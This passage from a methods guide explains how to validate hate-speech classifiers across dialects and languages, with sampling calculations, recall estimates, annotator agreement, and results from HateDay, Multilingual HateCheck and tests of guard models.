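The researcher scores both versions on every label the study uses. If the scores differ only in pairs like the third, the classifier is reacting to particular words. If they also differ in the first two, it has probably learned to penalise the dialect's grammar. Speakers of the dialect should write or check the sentences. Some pairs should be hostile, because a classifier that gives everything a low score would pass a test made only of harmless sentences.

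Matched sentences reveal a bias but don't measure how often it affects real tweets. Measuring that requires a random sample of tweets from each dialect, labelled for toxicity by people who know the dialect. Researchers should report the share of harmless tweets flagged together with the share of toxic tweets missed, because a low false-positive rate can be misleading on its own. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, for example, the larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 20% of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi, its lowest rate in any language, but it also missed most of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi.

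Small samples produce gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups with identical error rates of 10% and measured the average gap between the best and worst results:

| Tweets per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |

To check whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can shuffle the dialect labels among the tweets a few thousand times and count how often a gap that large appears. Tweets by the same author should stay together because they tend to share errors.

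With about 200 tweets per dialect, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference when a classifier's error rate is 20% on one dialect and 10% on the others. If the higher rate is 15%, the same chance requires about 800 tweets per dialect. Each dialect needs this many harmless tweets and this many toxic ones, because the two error rates are tested separately. If 5% of tweets are toxic, finding 200 toxic ones by random sampling means labelling about 4,000.

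### Remedies and what they cost

Telling annotators which dialect a text uses is the best-tested way to change the labels. But the experiment by Sap and colleagues couldn't show whether the new labels were more accurate, because it had no independent standard to check them against. Some annotators may have started to excuse real abuse.

Choosing different annotators does not guarantee a solution. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem data, yet the classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. Knowing the dialect probably matters more than general expertise in abuse. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta data were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether this affected the labels.

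In the Founta data, removing tweets that contain a reclaimed slur eliminated most of the dialect's correlation with the "hateful" label but slightly raised its correlation with "abusive", from 0.36 to 0.38. This filtering also discards tweets that use the slur as an attack.

It is more useful to label offensive language and hate separately. The classifier trained on the Davidson data put many black-aligned tweets containing the n-word in the "offensive" category, and Davidson and colleagues expect that without the separate labels it would have called many of them hate speech. But the false flags then fall under the offensive label and still distort counts of rude language.

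Larger models don't help every community equally. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the larger one raised the average AUC across nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81 but hardly helped in Arabic or romanised Hindi. The AUC gap between the best- and worst-scoring languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29.

As with languages, raising the threshold for one dialect reduces false flags but misses more abuse. Suppose two dialects each have 10,000 tweets, of which 500 are toxic, and the classifier finds 80% of the toxic tweets in both. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless tweets in dialect A and 15% in dialect B. Raising the threshold for B might reduce its wrong flags to 5% of harmless tweets, but the classifier might then find only 55% of the toxic ones.

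| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Dialect B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets found | 400 | 400 | 275 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 475 | 1,425 | 475 |
| All flags | 875 | 1,825 | 750 |

The higher threshold brings the flag counts closer together, but it also makes the classifier miss 125 more of dialect B's toxic tweets. If speakers of B mostly talk to one another, many of those tweets are abuse aimed at other speakers of B.

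A researcher who needs only a count can keep the same threshold and apply the prevalence correction to each dialect, using that dialect's error rates. In this example, the correction gives the true share of 5% for both dialects. It doesn't correct individual flags, so it doesn't help a platform decide which posts to remove.

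## Checking the classifier against hand-labelled tweets

Correcting a count requires the classifier's error rates on the tweets being counted. To get them, people have to read and label a sample of those tweets. Published accuracy figures can't replace this step, because most come from collections with far more abuse than Twitter has.

### HateDay: a random sample of one day

Tonneau and colleagues built *HateDay* to test how well hate-speech models work on ordinary tweets. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022 and divided them into twelve samples. Eight samples cover one language each: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian. The other four come from countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

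Mean average precision was 87.2% on functional tests, sets of sentences written to test one ability at a time. It fell to 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Hateful tweets averaged 0.7% of the samples, so random scores would have given an average precision of about 0.7%. The models did about 13 times better than that, but still poorly.

The first two figures look better than they are because their test data contain a high proportion of hate. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, a functional test in ten languages, 69.7% of the sentences are hateful, so random scores would get an average precision of about 70%. Academic datasets also contain a lot of hate because researchers search for it. Three widely used ones in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese are 32% to 42% hateful.

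Part of the drop in precision occurs because hateful tweets are rarer, and precision falls as a category gets rarer. The rest comes from the content of the other tweets. Offensive tweets, which swear at or insult people without attacking a protected group, were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. On average, 16 of the 50 highest-scoring tweets (32%) were offensive. A model that can tell hate from small talk but not from rudeness will do much worse on Twitter than on a dataset with few rude posts.

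The academic datasets also concentrated on the wrong target groups. The Spanish dataset used in *Multilingual HateCheck*, for example, covers hate against immigrants and women, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn how people attack other groups.

Each of the twelve samples in *HateDay* has only 31 to 430 hateful tweets, so the results for a single language or country are rough. The models date from August 2024.

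### Later results from the same day

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used newer models and 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day. For each language they compared Perspective's identity attack score with the five most downloaded open hate-speech classifiers. They also gave the tweets to GPT-5.1 with only a prompt.

No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets. Perspective was the best of the scoring models in most languages, but an open classifier was best for German. Results were worst in the non-European languages. Results for English, which has the most training data, were worse than those for several other European languages.

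The share of hateful tweets was 0.29%, less than half the earlier figure, although the tweets came from the same day. This time the annotators followed Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, and one researcher reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. The definition of hate and the checking procedure can evidently change the result as much as a classifier's errors can.

The models were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, about 145 of the hateful tweets would be among the 3,200 highest-scoring. Flagging all 3,200 would give a precision of under 5%, but someone reading them would find hate about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

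The labels are public, so a researcher choosing a replacement for Perspective can test it against them. The release includes tweet IDs but not the text, which the researcher has to retrieve from the platform.

### What human review costs

Reviewers who read the 10% of tweets with the highest scores would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most of the *HateDay* samples. In a collection of a million tweets, that is 100,000 tweets, which would take one person about 280 hours at ten seconds each. Tonneau and colleagues assume in their 2026 study that a careful reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour and that three people read each tweet. Under those assumptions, the job takes 3,000 hours of work and costs $60,000 at their wage of $20 an hour.

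Researchers need to read this many tweets only if they have to find the hateful ones, for instance to study who posts them. They can estimate how many there are from a much smaller sample.

The 2026 study simulated moderators who start with the tweets that score highest for hate and attract the most engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, they would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing most engagement with hate would have taken roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, because Arabic has more tweets and the models rank them less accurately.

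Preventing 80% of the engagement would cost 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together. For German it would cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under German law at the time. The researchers conclude that hate stays online more because of how platforms spend money than because of what the technology can do. Their figures count only engagement in a tweet's first ten minutes and assume that moderators act soon after it appears.

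### Functional tests across languages

A random sample of tweets shows how often a classifier fails, but may contain too few examples of any one kind of tweet to show why. Functional tests supply those examples. *Multilingual HateCheck* has 36,582, which native speakers adapted from the English HateCheck sentences or wrote themselves. They chose seven target groups for each language to suit the culture. The Hindi groups, for example, include lower-caste people.

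To try out the test, its makers trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. On unseen tweets from the same datasets, the model's macro-F1 was 85 out of 100 in Spanish, 76 in Italian and 73 in Portuguese. On the test's sentences, it was about 69 in all three languages. The table gives the percentage of these sentences the model classified correctly in six of the test's ten languages.

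| Sentences | Italian | Portuguese | German | Polish | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation | 95.0 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 52.1 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 51.1 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| Harmless swearing | 79.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 83.6 | 56.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 44.3 | 49.3 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 37.9 | 22.4 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
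| Negated hate | 33.6 | 19.3 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 10.0 |

The model tends to flag too much in Arabic and Hindi and too little in Polish. If it were used to count hateful tweets in all three languages, Polish users would appear less hateful than they are. The model also missed 57% of Spanish sentences that used a slur hatefully, its worst result on slurs in any language, even though it was trained on Spanish.

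Functional tests can't show which tool will do best on real tweets. In the functional test, the trained model beat Perspective's identity attack score in German, Italian and Portuguese, the only tested languages that the score covered at the time. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective outperformed academic models on random tweets. The two results involve different academic models and different versions of Perspective, so they are only loosely comparable, but a researcher who chose by functional test alone could well pick the wrong tool.

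### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used the English and multilingual sentences to test newer systems. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which develops competing systems and stands to gain if readers accept the paper's argument that existing systems rely too much on wording. The authors did release their code and every system's output, so others can check the numbers.

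In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless look-alike sentences flagged and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | TextDetox classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
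| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
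| Romanised Hindi | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

All three guard models flag fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language tested, but they also miss the most hate there. Counting only false positives would therefore make romanised Hindi look like the language they handle most fairly. The word list flags nothing in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the sentences are in Latin letters.

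The same threshold can produce different kinds of errors in different languages, as the TextDetox classifier shows. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. In both languages, it was poor at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones.

Systems were reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the annotators themselves labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The systems matched people there mainly because the people did badly. A validation therefore has to allow for errors in the hand labels.

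### A worked validation

Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 tweets as hateful. The researcher takes random samples of the flagged and the unflagged tweets, and annotators label both.

| | Tweets | Checked | Hateful in sample | Estimated hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 400 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 3 (0.3%) | 294 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,400 | 83 | 694 |

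Precision is 20%, and recall follows from the estimated totals:

recall = 400 ÷ (400 + 294) = 58%

Pooling the two samples would greatly overstate the classifier's recall, because each flagged tweet in the sample represents five tweets in the collection, while each unflagged one represents 98. The classifier had flagged 80 of the 83 tweets that the annotators found hateful, so the pooled recall would be 96%.

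Precision is fairly certain, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. The recall estimate is less certain because it depends on only three hateful tweets found in a sample of 1,000. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the classifier could have missed as few as 61 hateful tweets or as many as 857. Even if the estimate of 400 correct flags were exact, recall could be anywhere from 32% to 87%. The same range of misses puts prevalence, estimated at 0.7%, between 0.5% and 1.3%.

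Labelling more flagged tweets would barely help. The table shows the effect of checking more unflagged tweets, assuming the researcher keeps finding hate at the same rate.

| Unflagged tweets checked | Hateful tweets found | Hateful tweets missed (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 61 to 857 | 32% to 87% |
| 4,000 | 12 | about 150 to 510 | 44% to 72% |
| 10,000 | 30 | about 200 to 420 | 49% to 67% |

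If three people each label the same 10,000 tweets at 100 an hour, the work takes 300 hours in total. The annotators in the 2026 study earned between $5 and $24 an hour depending on country and experience, so the labelling would cost $1,500 to $7,200 per language.

### How many tweets to label

When estimating recall, the number of hateful tweets found matters more than the number of tweets read. For a rare category, a reasonable minimum is 30 hateful tweets among the unflagged ones, though even that leaves a wide confidence interval. For common categories such as general toxicity, a few hundred tweets may contain 30 toxic ones.

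If a sample of n tweets contains no hateful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. In this example, the classifier could have missed as many as about 294 hateful tweets even if a sample of 1,000 unflagged tweets contained none.

Sampling by score gives a more precise estimate of the number of misses from the same number of checks. Suppose 240 of the 294 missed tweets are among the 8,000 that scored just below the threshold, and 54 are among the other 90,000. Checking about 380 tweets from the first group and 620 from the second would reduce the typical error in the estimate from about 170 to about 110. A plain random sample would have to be more than twice as large to match that. Most of the checks are still needed in the low-scoring group, because even a tiny rate of hate adds up over 90,000 tweets.

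A sample with repeated material is less informative than its size suggests. Sabadin and colleagues tested about 140 implicit-hate sentences per language, but these came from only about 20 templates. This made the chance differences between languages about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent sentences. Twenty tweets by one angry user cause the same problem, so it's sensible to limit the number per author.

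The researcher should draw the sample from the collection being studied, after cleaning it. In the 2026 study, collecting tweets late hardly changed the share that were hateful. After five months, 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, but other tweets had disappeared almost as often.

### Annotators and disagreement

High agreement between annotators can be misleading when a category is rare. In *HateDay*, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, largely because most tweets are obviously neutral. Suppose two people read 1,000 tweets and each marks ten as hateful, with five in common. They agree on 990 tweets, or 99%, but on only a third of the 15 tweets that at least one of them marked.

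Researchers therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 1% of tweets at random would agree on 98.02% of them. If the observed agreement is 99%, kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or 0.49. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2026 study got almost the same value, 0.50, for its three categories, using a version of kappa for three annotators. The table gives the study's results for each sample of 45,000 tweets, a third of which the researchers selected for high engagement.

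| Sample | Kappa | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 162 |
| English | 0.42 | 114 |
| French | 0.51 | 314 |
| German | 0.62 | 214 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 84 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 97 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 199 |
| Turkish | 0.65 | 192 |
| India | 0.63 | 294 |
| Kenya | 0.51 | 117 |
| Nigeria | 0.53 | 107 |
| United States | 0.64 | 137 |

Annotators agreed much more on American tweets than on English tweets from around the world, possibly because they find it easier to judge tweets from a country they know. Low agreement limits what a validation can establish. When a classifier's label for a Spanish tweet differs from the majority's, the mistake may be one that many Spanish speakers would make too.

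Some disagreement over labels is due to error. *Multilingual HateCheck* reports that, in a review of disputed sentences, most disputes arose because annotators hadn't followed the guidelines, for instance by labelling an obvious slur as harmless. Other disputes are about what the tweet means, and training annotators better won't settle them.

The 2026 study is a good model for the procedure, with a few additions:

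- **Use at least three native speakers per language,** from different regions or dialect communities where possible. Give them a written definition with examples of borderline cases, and let them stop if the material distresses them.
- **Hide the scores and mix flagged with unflagged tweets.** Annotators who know that the classifier flagged a tweet may look for reasons to agree.
- **Test their attention.** People who read hundreds of neutral tweets in a row start to skim. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known positives in each batch of 2,500 tweets, two of them hateful, and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed any.
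- **Discuss tweets without a majority, and review every tweet with even one vote for hate.** Among 423 tweets that the 2026 study finally counted as hateful, only 103 had three votes for hate, 151 had two and 169 had one. A simple majority vote would have lost the last group, 40% of the total. The review can't recover hate that all three annotators overlooked, and it gives the reviewer a lot of influence, so a second reviewer is worth having.
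- **Keep every individual vote and calculate the results more than once.** Requiring three votes would leave 103 of those 423 tweets, and requiring two would leave 254. If a conclusion holds under one rule and fails under the other, it depends on the annotators as much as on the tweets.
- **Don't let a language model supply the reference labels.** *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used an automated judge to label about 16,500 machine-written texts, and one of the researchers labelled only those for which the judge gave no usable answer. This is cheap, but it risks the same circular testing as grading classifiers against Perspective's scores.
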